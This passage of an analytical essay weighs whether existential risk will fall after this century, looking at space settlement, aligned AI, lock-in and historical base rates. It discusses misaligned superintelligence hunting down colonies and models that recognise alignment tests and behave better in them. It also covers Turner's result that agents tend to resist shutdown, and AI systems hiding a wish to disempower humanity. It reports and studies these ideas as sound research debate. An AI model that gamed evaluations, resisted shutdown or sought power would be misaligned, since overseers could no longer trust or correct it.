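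A civilization might also send a backup without sending people. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes small, self-repairing interstellar probes that carry archives, genomes and instruments. To limit the danger from self-replication, a civilization could allow only a fixed number of copies, or none. Such probes would be easier to launch than a colony, but genomes alone do not preserve humanity. Machines at the destination would have to create people from the genomes and raise them, so the plan depends on reliable autonomous AI.

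### Settlements that cut themselves off

Rendall argues that the risk from misaligned AI is less correlated across worlds than Ord suggests, because a transmission can take over a distant world only if somebody there receives it. Some groups would leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons and others to preserve humanity, and many would avoid contact. Rendall admits that isolation would be imperfect, since even twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio. But a settlement might have its own superintelligence to block hostile messages, and humanity could have a long future even if only a minority of settlements survived.

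Suppose there are ten settlements, each with an independent 20% chance of escaping a shared catastrophe. The chance that none escapes is 0.8^10, or about 10.7%. The 10% floor would then fall to about 1.1%, or to about 1.3% if local catastrophes can destroy the settlements that escape.

But the escapes may not be independent. Suppose no settlement can escape half of all shared catastrophes, while each has a 40% chance of escaping the other half. Each settlement's overall chance of escaping is still 20%, but the risk of losing them all can be much higher. The table shows the chance per century that a shared catastrophe destroys every settlement, leaving out local disasters.

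| Number of settlements | Independent 20% chance of escape | Half of shared catastrophes inescapable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

If each settlement's chance of escaping a catastrophe is independent of the others', fifty settlements reduce the risk to about one in a million, but if half of the catastrophes are inescapable, adding more settlements after the first ten barely reduces it. Rendall gives good reasons to think that some settlements would try to hide. But his argument also requires that these attempts not all fail for the same reason, and a superintelligence that had learned to find one hidden settlement could probably find others.

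The survivors would also have to resettle other worlds. Otherwise, an isolated settlement would face later centuries without the protection that the original ten had given one another.

#### Whether a settlement could manage without Earth

Rendall suggests that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology, or because a disaster had returned them to Neolithic conditions. Kai Williams objected in the comments that people probably cannot live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's, and that settlements may depend on manufacturing on Earth for some time. This seems right for the rest of the solar system. If people could live without such technology on some Earth-like planet, they still might never recover, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe.

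Another commenter, Arepo, replied that a settlement could be useful without being fully independent, as long as it could outlast a disaster such as a nuclear winter or an airborne pandemic and then send people back to Earth. A settlement with a few decades of supplies might meet this much easier standard, but it would not help if a hostile AI still controlled the Earth when the supplies ran out.

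### Attack and defence over long distances

A commenter called titotal pointed out that an AI that wanted to kill everyone could physically hunt down space settlements, because an automated killer probe is far easier to send than a human colony. A present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto, and settlements on other planets would be more fragile than cities on Earth.

Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to bother with distant hermits. Titotal replied that the same is true of isolated islanders on Earth. If an AI would kill them anyway, for example to use all available matter for computing, it would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto. So anyone who thinks misaligned AI would cause extinction on Earth can't easily argue that it would ignore colonies elsewhere. Someone who expects it to take control but leave some people alive could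 make that argument more consistently.

Rendall also argued that distance favours the defender, because an attacker in space would have to project force over vast distances while the defenders watched it coming. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether anyone can measure the balance between attack and defence, but he thinks most of those who find the idea useful believe the balance tends to favour defence.

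The political scientist Daniel Deudney has warned that beams from giant lasers could cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Arepo cited an estimate that lasers work only within about one light-second against a target that can react. Even at its closest, Mars is about three light-minutes from Earth. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on JordanStone's post, argued that range matters because destroying something very far away requires concentrating energy on a tiny area, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably. He called this only one argument and was not very confident in it.

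Distance probably favours the defender when the two sides are about equally strong. Ćirković claims that defenders have an overwhelming advantage in interstellar conflict, except when one side has vastly better technology. That exception would cover a superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth and then attacked a small colony. The usual balance between attack and defence is therefore a poor guide to the catastrophe many pessimists fear most.

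### Whether expansion would add new dangers

Some critics think settling space would make extinction more likely. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that humanity should give up large-scale expansion and use space for arms control and the protection of Earth. Settlers would need to move asteroids, which could also be used as weapons. He thinks these "planetoid bombs" could be millions of times as destructive as all nuclear weapons combined. Independent worlds would have no common government to prevent wars, and Earth would have many disadvantages in fighting them. Over time, people on different worlds might become separate species, giving them more reasons to fight.

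According to Roy's (2020) review of *Dark Skies*, Deudney also expects settlements to be less free than their supporters hope. One unstable person could destroy a fragile habitat, so its government might have to watch everyone closely.

Roy, a retired engineer, objects that people will develop AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering on Earth whether or not they settle space. He suggests that settlement could make this research safer by moving it to isolated stations, which others could destroy if something dangerous escaped. Colonies might also restrain a tyrannical world government that faced no other outside threat. These are real benefits, but the first depends on noticing the escape in time, and the second depends on the colonies being able to resist conquest by that government. Roy agrees with Deudney that Earth would remain vital, because settlements would probably have to keep importing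 living things from it.

The philosopher Émile Torres makes a related argument about settlement over much greater distances. Torres expects it to produce many posthuman species with different cultures and interests, living in constant fear of one another, and argues that no central government could keep the peace among them. In the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), Torres concluded that colonizing the universe could make human annihilation more likely. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's advice on when to begin colonizing: "the longer the delay, the better".

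#### Ćirković's answer

Ćirković replies that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement as one. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, and years or decades to reach nearby stars, which is comparable to the delays ancient empires coped with. Only a civilization spread across the whole galaxy would face delays of thousands of years. Problems of government at that scale are no reason to expect a colony on Mars to start a deadly war.

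He also thinks that war between stars would be pointless. Defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came to take, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. Anyone who wanted to spread an ideology could do so far more easily by radio. He argues that if diversity leads to war, the people of Earth will become more diverse too, and will be able to reach one another much more easily. Preventing this would require a repressive government.

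Ćirković is less convincing when he says that posthumans will no longer have the aggression that humans evolved through natural selection. He acknowledges that they might fight over incompatible goals instead, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks such conflicts would be a major cause of war.

Ćirković's answer to Torres does not refute much of Deudney's case. Ćirković argues that interstellar distances would protect settlements, but the asteroid weapons Deudney describes would work within the solar system, the only place people are likely to settle in the next few centuries. During that time, people would have the new weapons without that protection.

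The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* describes Deudney's conclusion as a choice between never settling space and waiting several centuries. If settlement mainly protects people against natural disasters, waiting adds little risk. Five more centuries on Earth alone would carry a natural risk of about 0.05% on Ord's figure, so even a small added danger from asteroid weapons could outweigh that risk. Waiting would be more dangerous if settlements also gave good protection against pandemics.

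### More worlds, more chances of disaster

Expansion could increase risk even if no settlement attacked another. JordanStone lists disasters that might start in one star system and spread through the galaxy. One is a self-replicating machine that hunts for signs of life. Another is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. If each of a million settlements has a small chance of starting such a disaster, the total risk can be very large.

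Ord set out a simple model of the problem in his comment on the post. Suppose that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilization everywhere. Survivors can resettle any planet that fails. With n planets, the total risk is approximately

0.1^n + n/1,000,000,

as long as n is not too large. It falls from 10% with one planet to about 1% with two. It is lowest with six, at about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is about 63% per century.

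Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, and they start from a very low chance of galaxy-wide catastrophe. If each settlement in the earlier illustration instead has its own 10% chance of starting a shared catastrophe, adding a second settlement raises the total risk from 16.3% to 19.4%. Settling space can make risk very low only if people have already found another way to make shared catastrophes rare.

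Whether the danger grows in this way depends on what physics allows. Ćirković considers it unreasonable to suppose that anyone could build a weapon that could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would require at least as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and the destruction would take tens of millions of years. This is a good argument against weapons that scatter the stars, but self-replicating machines could kill the inhabitants without disturbing the stars.

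JordanStone thinks such machines are certainly possible and gives them a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilization. Finnveden doubts this, because an advanced civilization could probably detect and destroy them before they became too powerful. JordanStone also puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%. Finnveden replied that the survey behind this figure gave a much lower probability that technology could trigger it. Both are guessing about physics that nobody understands well. But if even one such disaster is possible and has no defence, the risk depends heavily on how many worlds could cause it.

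JordanStone argues that a galaxy-wide catastrophe is inevitable because even a tiny probability adds up over enough time and enough worlds. It isn't inevitable if the probability keeps falling quickly enough, but the probability would have to fall extremely far. With 100 billion settled star systems, keeping the total risk at 1% per century would require each system to have no more than a one in ten trillion chance per century of starting such a catastrophe.

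*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) raises a similar worry about a civilization that moves to another star. It argues that groups which break away may diverge in ideology and technology and eventually return as enemies. This "fragmentation risk" grows with time and the number of groups, so the paper concludes that it would outweigh the risk from astronomical events and give the civilization reason to migrate together. But a civilization that stays together gives up the protection that separate settlements would offer against local disasters.

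Ord suggests making most settlements incapable of causing a galaxy-wide disaster. Some might contain only machines that harvest energy. In others, people could live with simple technology or in virtual worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. He would also like all settlements to share a constitution that bans hostile acts and advanced weapons. A commenter called Buck thinks people could enforce such rules by sending AI monitors with the settlers. Finnveden expects very capable AI to arrive long before interstellar settlement and, if people have solved the problem of aligning it, to have plenty of time to work out good solutions.

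## Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Settling space would give people little protection from a hostile superintelligence, and some plans for keeping distant settlements peaceful depend on AI to enforce the rules. Many defenders of the time of perils hypothesis rely on AI more directly, because they think that misaligned AI is the greatest danger of this century and that aligned AI would make later centuries safe.

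*High risk, low reward* does not answer this argument. The footnote that sets AI aside mentions one version, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single entity takes control of civilization and manages existential risks. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said that people who give up the other arguments for the hypothesis turn to this one.

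### How AI could make safety last

To end the danger, aligned AI would first have to become capable of managing the other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics. It would also have to stop anyone from building a misaligned AI strong enough to overpower it. Then it would have to keep doing both for a very long time.

Bostrom's version involves what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government, a dictator or an AI. A singleton has no rivals, so it faces no arms race and can ban a dangerous technology everywhere at once. Shulman's AI police would do much the same job without a single ruler, by enforcing treaties between several powers.

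*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, explains how such protection could last. Human institutions change as their leaders die and new leaders reinterpret the rules. An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of its original systems, ask them how to apply a rule to a new case, and replace any system whose goals had changed.

Digital copies also make it possible to correct errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about three in 10,000. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. But copying can't remove a mistake in the original, because every copy will contain it.

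Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that people have solved the alignment problem, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely to happen.

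The same methods would preserve a dictator's goals just as well. A permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so *AGI and Lock-In* supports the claim that the danger is temporary better than any claim that humanity will avoid catastrophe. The first claim is enough for the time of perils hypothesis, which only concerns the level of risk after humanity has survived the dangerous period.

### Whether protecting is as easy as destroying

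David Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities divides the argument from AI into 18 premises, five of which concern whether aligned AI would bring lasting safety. Bernard assigns the premises no probabilities and notes that many of them are correlated, so multiplying 18 separate guesses together would be a mistake. For example, an AI that could prevent pandemics would probably also be better at stopping a misaligned AI.

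According to the report, even very advanced AI probably could not eliminate every other risk. AI might predict a supervolcanic eruption but be unable to prevent it. War between great powers could be even harder to prevent, especially if AI speeds up an arms race. The volcano is a minor problem for the pessimist because natural risk is so small, while war and engineered pathogens matter much more.

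Thorstad doubts that settlements on other planets could survive a hostile superintelligence. One reply is that an AI capable of killing everyone on several planets could presumably, if it were aligned, do a great deal to protect them. If such an AI could defeat every army and find every hidden survivor, it could also find a secret bioweapons laboratory and shut it down. Pessimists who think AI could be that dangerous therefore can't easily deny that it could also be very useful.

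Still, protecting humanity is harder than destroying it in one respect, because a protector has to stop every attempt when a single success is enough to destroy humanity. Suppose there are twenty independent ways to destroy humanity, somebody tries each of them once a century, and aligned AI has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt. The total risk is still 18% per century, close to the pessimist's estimate for today. To reduce this to 0.1%, AI would need a 99.995% chance of stopping each attempt.

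These numbers probably exaggerate the difficulty. Serious attempts to destroy humanity may be very rare, and one measure can block many of them. For instance, clean indoor air protects against every airborne pathogen. A protector that arrives first can also build defences with the help of governments, while an attacker has to work in secret.

But an aligned AI has to respect limits that a hostile one can ignore. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may have to accept less capable AI to reduce the risk of misalignment. If biological weapons turn out to be easier to make than to defend against, AI would have to stop people from using them, and the necessary surveillance might be politically unacceptable. The symmetry reply shows that a sufficiently powerful AI would be able to protect humanity, but not that people would let it.

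AI could also become dangerous before it could protect people. A system doesn't have to be superintelligent to threaten humanity. One that helped a small group design a pathogen would raise the risk immediately, but governments might need years to build the detectors and filters that a more advanced system recommended.

### Stopping later misaligned AI

Aligning one AI system does not prevent someone else from building a misaligned one later. An aligned AI that controlled most of the world's computing power and weapons would have a large advantage over any newcomer, and *AGI and Lock-In* suggests it could probably hold off challengers. Rethink Priorities calls such claims speculative. Nobody knows how large the advantage would have to be, or which freedoms people would have to give up to preserve it.

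Being first does not guarantee a lasting lead. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's progress on a broad index of AI capabilities became about twice as fast in 2024, which took it past its competitors, and Anthropic caught up when its own progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. If leads are this short, the developer of the first aligned AI would have to act quickly, either to stop its rivals or to agree on rules with them.

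Stopping them by force would be close to seizing world power, one of the outcomes people hope aligned AI will prevent. An agreement is safer, but it brings back the problem of getting competing countries and companies to cooperate. AI could make an agreement easier to verify but can't make the parties want one.

### Staying aligned

Rethink Priorities says that AI must resist attempts to corrupt it and avoid value drift, which the organization defines as a divergence between AI's goals and those of humanity at the time. By this definition, AI could drift even if its goals never changed, because humanity's goals could change. If people had locked in the moral views of 1800, an AI that faithfully enforced them today would be badly misaligned with most people.

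A narrower goal would avoid much of this problem. AI could preserve a few rules against weapons of mass destruction and dangerous AI, and leave people free to change everything else. The rules would still need interpreting, because nobody can list in advance every technology that might become a weapon. But people seem more likely to always want to avoid extinction than to always agree with their ancestors about how to live.

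AI systems will probably also need replacing as technology improves, and each replacement is another chance for something to go wrong. If a new system takes over every ten years, the probability of a fatal mistake at each handover has to be below about one in 10,000 to keep this risk under 0.1% per century. If a new system takes over every month, that probability has to be below about one in 1.2 million. An institution could avoid these handovers by banning further improvement, but then it would have to make sure nobody else improved their systems.

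Testing alone could hardly establish such low failure rates. To be 95% confident that a handover fails less than once in 10,000 times, engineers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. The trials would also have to resemble real use. In the *Notes* of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) describe having AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds of test apart, often because an environment looks fake. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

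Researchers may find better ways to check a model's goals, such as examining its internal workings, and more capable AI could help them. Several independent systems could also monitor one another, so that a single faulty replacement would do little harm. Both ideas could greatly reduce the risk, though monitoring would fail if all the systems shared the same flaw.

### Bad actors and unknown dangers

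An AI that faithfully serves its developers can still do terrible things if they want it to. Rethink Priorities calls such a system intent-aligned, and worries that terrorists might use one to attack people or that groups might use one to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. It also worries that owners with no interest in settling space might prevent a much larger future. Such owners could waste humanity's potential without making extinction more likely.

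The danger of capture grows with the protection that AI provides. A system that can find every secret laboratory can also find every dissident, and whoever gained control of it might never lose power. Dividing control among several countries would make capture harder, but would also make it easier for one country to block action against a real threat.

The last of the five premises is that no unknown danger destroys humanity before AI can deal with it. A very capable AI might discover a danger in theory before anyone could build it, much earlier than people have usually learned about new weapons. But AI would also speed up invention, so there would be more to discover and less time to respond. The safest course would be for AI to slow dangerous research until defences were ready, which again requires somebody to give it that authority.

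### Whether AI will become powerful enough

Thorstad's main reply to the argument from AI is that its proponents attribute extraordinary powers to AI without explaining where those powers will come from. He told Into AI Safety that people who do this are relying on a "singularity story", whether they admit it or not.

The singularity hypothesis is that AI systems will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. The usual proposed mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI still. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, Thorstad argues that this is unlikely, partly because good ideas get harder to find.

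The effect of diminishing returns depends on how steep they are. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of AI research, and that the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling needs the same amount of work, it takes one month, the one after takes two weeks, and ability rises without limit within four months. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, every doubling takes two months and growth is merely exponential. Growth slows only if the work more than doubles each time.

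One of Thorstad's examples is the computer chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. There were about 21 doublings in the period they studied, so each needed only about 15% more research than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the speed of research, progress would have accelerated rapidly.

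Thorstad argues more convincingly that large increases in computing power often produce modest gains in performance. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvement. If each doubling of the hardware speeds up research by only 10% but requires 15% more work than the last, each doubling will take longer than the one before.

Some evidence suggests the effect on research is now larger than that. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa, also in METR's *Notes*, argued in July 2026 that on standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents make Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, so a laboratory's overall progress may speed up by less.

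The argument for lasting safety requires AI to become capable enough to protect humanity, which could happen through steady progress without a singularity. Slower progress would lengthen the perilous period, which would make a cut in this century's risk less valuable. Diminishing returns would weaken the argument more if they permanently kept AI from becoming that capable, but Thorstad's evidence about the pace of progress doesn't show that they would.

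### Progress in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provides striking recent evidence about the pace of AI progress by publishing OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At that rate, the loss falls more in six months than it did in the previous three years.

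This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress is already running out. But even if returns are diminishing, so that the same improvement takes more work, progress can still speed up if people add enough work and computing power. To test for diminishing returns, one would have to compare the fall in loss with the resources that produced it.

gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the company is catching up, and self-improving AI has little to do with it. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out, whereas self-improvement could keep it falling quickly or make it fall faster. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

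Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly through later training and longer reasoning. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because the sample of text is small.

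Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The speed-ups that nostalgebraist describes at OpenAI and Anthropic were each about twofold. He suggests Anthropic's may be the same one-off gain from reasoning that OpenAI had already made.

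The record is evidence that AI will soon become powerful enough both to threaten and to protect humanity, but it is much weaker evidence for lasting safety. A model can get better at predicting code without getting better at doing what people intend, and faster progress leaves less time to make sure that it does.

Senior scientists at both companies seem to share this concern. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's proposal that AI companies adopt common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his own company's loss curve. He wrote that uncertainty about alignment makes it essential to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Keeping to such limits would give companies more time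 to get the transition right, but would not by itself make the world safe afterwards.

### What doubt about AI's power would change

Someone who doubts that AI will become very powerful has less reason to expect it to protect humanity, but also less reason to fear it. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of this century's existential risk to misaligned AI. Without that danger, his estimate would fall from one in six to roughly 7%. If the remaining risk per century stayed the same, humanity could expect to last another 12 or 13 centuries, even without aligned AI to reduce it.

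Suppose powerful AI would bring a 20% risk this century and then reduce risk to 0.01% per century, while weaker AI would leave it at 7% per century permanently. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 200v if AI becomes powerful and 0.1v if it doesn't. Someone who considers the two equally likely should value the cut at about 100v. If people who survived the arrival of powerful AI had only a 10% chance of gaining lasting protection from it, that value would fall to about 10v.

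Nearly all the value of work on existential risk comes from the possibility that AI becomes powerful. Doubts about AI's power therefore reduce that value roughly in proportion, and only very strong doubts eliminate it. Thorstad can consistently reject both the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival and the claim that it would protect humanity, since he told Into AI Safety that he thinks existential risk is much lower than people believe. A pessimist who expects AI to be powerful enough to kill everyone has much less reason to doubt that it could be powerful enough to protect them.

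### Whether AI would seek power

AI might become very powerful without trying to take control. Those who expect it to try usually appeal to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that defenders of the thesis have not established a version strong enough to show that AI threatens humanity.

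AI might find power useful and still refuse to harm people to get it, just as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show an existential risk, one has to argue that many AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Alexander Turner and colleagues argued mathematically in 2021 that agents will tend to resist shutdown. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. If the agent shuts down, it stays in one state forever, while its other choices keep several states within reach. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour staying active as favour shutting down, because there are more active states in which a high reward might land. They also conjecture that agents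 will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and never leave. If so, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would treat these states as much the same as being shut down, then the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

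He also objects that training does not assign values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. These are strong objections to using the theorem to predict the behaviour of trained AI, but they leave open what values training produces in real systems.

Thorstad's evidence is thinner here. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. In one of his examples, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. He thinks language models are much less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible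 moral reasons.

The answer is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do if it had real power and a strong incentive to misbehave. As Thorstad himself points out, a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have good reason not to admit it.

If he is nonetheless right that advanced AI would rarely seek power at humanity's expense, AI is less dangerous, and an AI able to protect people would be more likely to do so. That would make a long future more likely. There would also be less risk to remove, so if the perilous period is short, work on reducing this century's risk would be worth less.

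## What past survival and base rates can show

None of the proposed causes is certain to reduce existential risk, so it matters what people should expect without them. Risk might fall, stay the same or keep rising, and any of these can look like the default, depending on which period of history one chooses.

### Two hundred thousand years of natural risk

Human extinction has never happened, so its rate can't be estimated by counting past cases, and any list of natural hazards might leave some out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid both problems by using only how long humans have survived. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). A rate that would have made humanity's survival very unlikely is probably too high.

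*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of one in 14,000 a year, it would have had about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been 10%. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and the same 10% standard gives an upper bound of one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 per century. This is close to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000.

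Extinction rates for other species are roughly the same. A typical hominin species lasted about 970,000 years, and the highest estimate for mammals is about one extinction per 560,000 years. The bound of one in 870,000 may therefore be slightly too strict, especially since a genus survives as long as any of its species does. But people now live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, which should make them harder to wipe out than most mammals.

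The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it is of little use for estimating human-caused risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If a nuclear war had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk.

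The long record therefore supports the first half of the time of perils hypothesis. If pessimists are right about this century, risk was very low for a very long time and then rose steeply. The record cannot show whether risk will later fall.

### Histories that nobody could observe

Humanity's long survival may not show that the extinction rate was low. Anyone who estimates the rate from their own species' survival must belong to a species that survived long enough to do so. The rate could therefore have been high and our ancestors lucky.

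Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the effect of survivorship bias by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. In their simplest model, this ability has the same chance of appearing each year. Even if it usually takes far longer than 200,000 years, correcting for the bias raises the upper bounds by less than a factor of two.

Species that survived a high risk of extinction by luck would also have developed science quickly. If species typically died out after 1,000 years and needed a million years on average to develop science, a few would still develop it unusually early. Their scientists would typically find that their species was only about 1,000 years old, whereas ours is 200,000 years old.

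The bias becomes severe only if it is nearly impossible for science to develop early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, however high the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed schedule implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of such developments seems to have varied a lot.

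### The short record since 1945

By the same reasoning, the years since 1945 should count almost in full as evidence, because people could already study their own survival when the period began. But that is only about 81 years. Under the 10% standard, surviving that long rules out only extinction rates above about 2.8% a year, or 94% per century.

Humanity's survival since 1945 is very weak evidence against pessimistic estimates of existential risk. If the risk had been a steady 20% per century, humanity would have had about an 83% chance of surviving until now, compared with 99.9% if the risk had been 0.1% per century. Someone who gave the two rates even odds in 1945 should now give the lower one only about 54%.

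*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n trials without a failure, the chance of failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If each year since 1945 is a trial, the risk is about 1.2% next year and 55% over the next hundred years. If the trials go back 200,000 years, the risk over the next hundred years is 0.05%.

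The answers differ a thousandfold depending on which years count as tests of the same danger. Laplace's rule also assumes at the start that every annual rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and 81 years are too few to outweigh that assumption. So the 55% figure is no better a base rate than the 0.05% one.

The record of smaller disasters is a more useful guide to existential risk than humanity's survival so far. A nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of survivors, so survivorship bias cannot explain why none has happened. But estimating existential risk from this record requires a judgement about how often a war or pandemic would kill everyone, and there is no record of that.

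### The silence of the sky

Other civilizations, if there were any, might provide the record that humanity lacks. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1998 that, since nobody has seen a civilization that spreads across its galaxy, at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilization must be extremely improbable. He called this obstacle the Great Filter.

*The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) distinguishes an early filter, which humanity has already passed, from a late one that lies ahead. The early filter might be the evolution of complex cells, which seems to have happened only once on Earth, and the late one might be self-destruction. Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile, because independently evolved life there would suggest that life starts easily, which would make a late filter more likely.

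If many civilizations have reached humanity's stage, the lack of visible alien expansion is evidence against the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose a million did so, early enough for any expansion to be visible from Earth by now. We would have at least a 10% chance of seeing none only if each civilization's chance of spreading visibly were at most about one in 430,000. Few, if any, could then have become safe and gone on to settle their galaxies.

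But there may have been no others. To show how the early steps could explain the empty sky, Hanson supposed eleven hard steps, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance of passing all eleven is 10^-22, and the observable universe has roughly 10^22 stars, so the expected number of expanding civilizations is about one. If every civilization managed the step of avoiding self-destruction, that number would rise only to about a hundred, and the sky could easily look just as empty.

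Earth's history is little help in deciding between these possibilities. Hanson showed that if a planet gets through several very hard steps in a limited time, each step takes about equally long on average, however much their difficulty differs. We therefore can't infer how improbable a step was from how long it took on Earth. This is severe survivorship bias on a much larger scale.

Even a late filter need not be an existential catastrophe. The filters Wilman and colleagues consider include limits on energy or technology that would make settling a galaxy impractical, and a civilization facing such limits could live safely at home for a very long time. Misaligned AI also does not easily explain why we see no signs of aliens, because a system that had destroyed its makers might spread through the galaxy itself. Some critics add that the search for aliens has barely begun, though Wilman and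 colleagues reply that a galaxy-wide expansion should have been easy to notice.

We have found no sign of other civilizations. This is evidence against the idea that the universe is full of civilizations that survive a dangerous period and then expand, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that humanity will survive its own dangerous period.

### Forecasts that stop at 2100

Expert forecasts don't make up for how little history this danger has. The estimates from Ord, Rees and the Oxford conference all concern roughly the present century, so they can't show whether risk will be lower in 2300. They support pessimism, but neither the time of perils nor persistent risk.

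In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 170 forecasters and subject experts debated long-run dangers and also forecast pandemic risks for dates up to 2100. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reports that the experts' median probability that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period was about 1.2% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100.

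These figures imply that the annual risk falls about sevenfold after 2050, which looks like a small time of perils. But the same experts' answers about natural pathogens imply a threefold fall after 2050, and it is less clear why natural risk should drop so sharply at that date. People may fail to add enough risk for the later decades. The superforecasters, who had good records on short-term questions, gave median estimates that imply a fall of only about a fifth for engineered pathogens.

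The two groups also disagree about the present danger. Clancy estimates that the experts' figure for the annual risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. If they differ that much about this century, their forecasts for later centuries would probably not settle whether the risk will fall sharply, even if someone had asked for them.

### Whether persistent risk needs no defence

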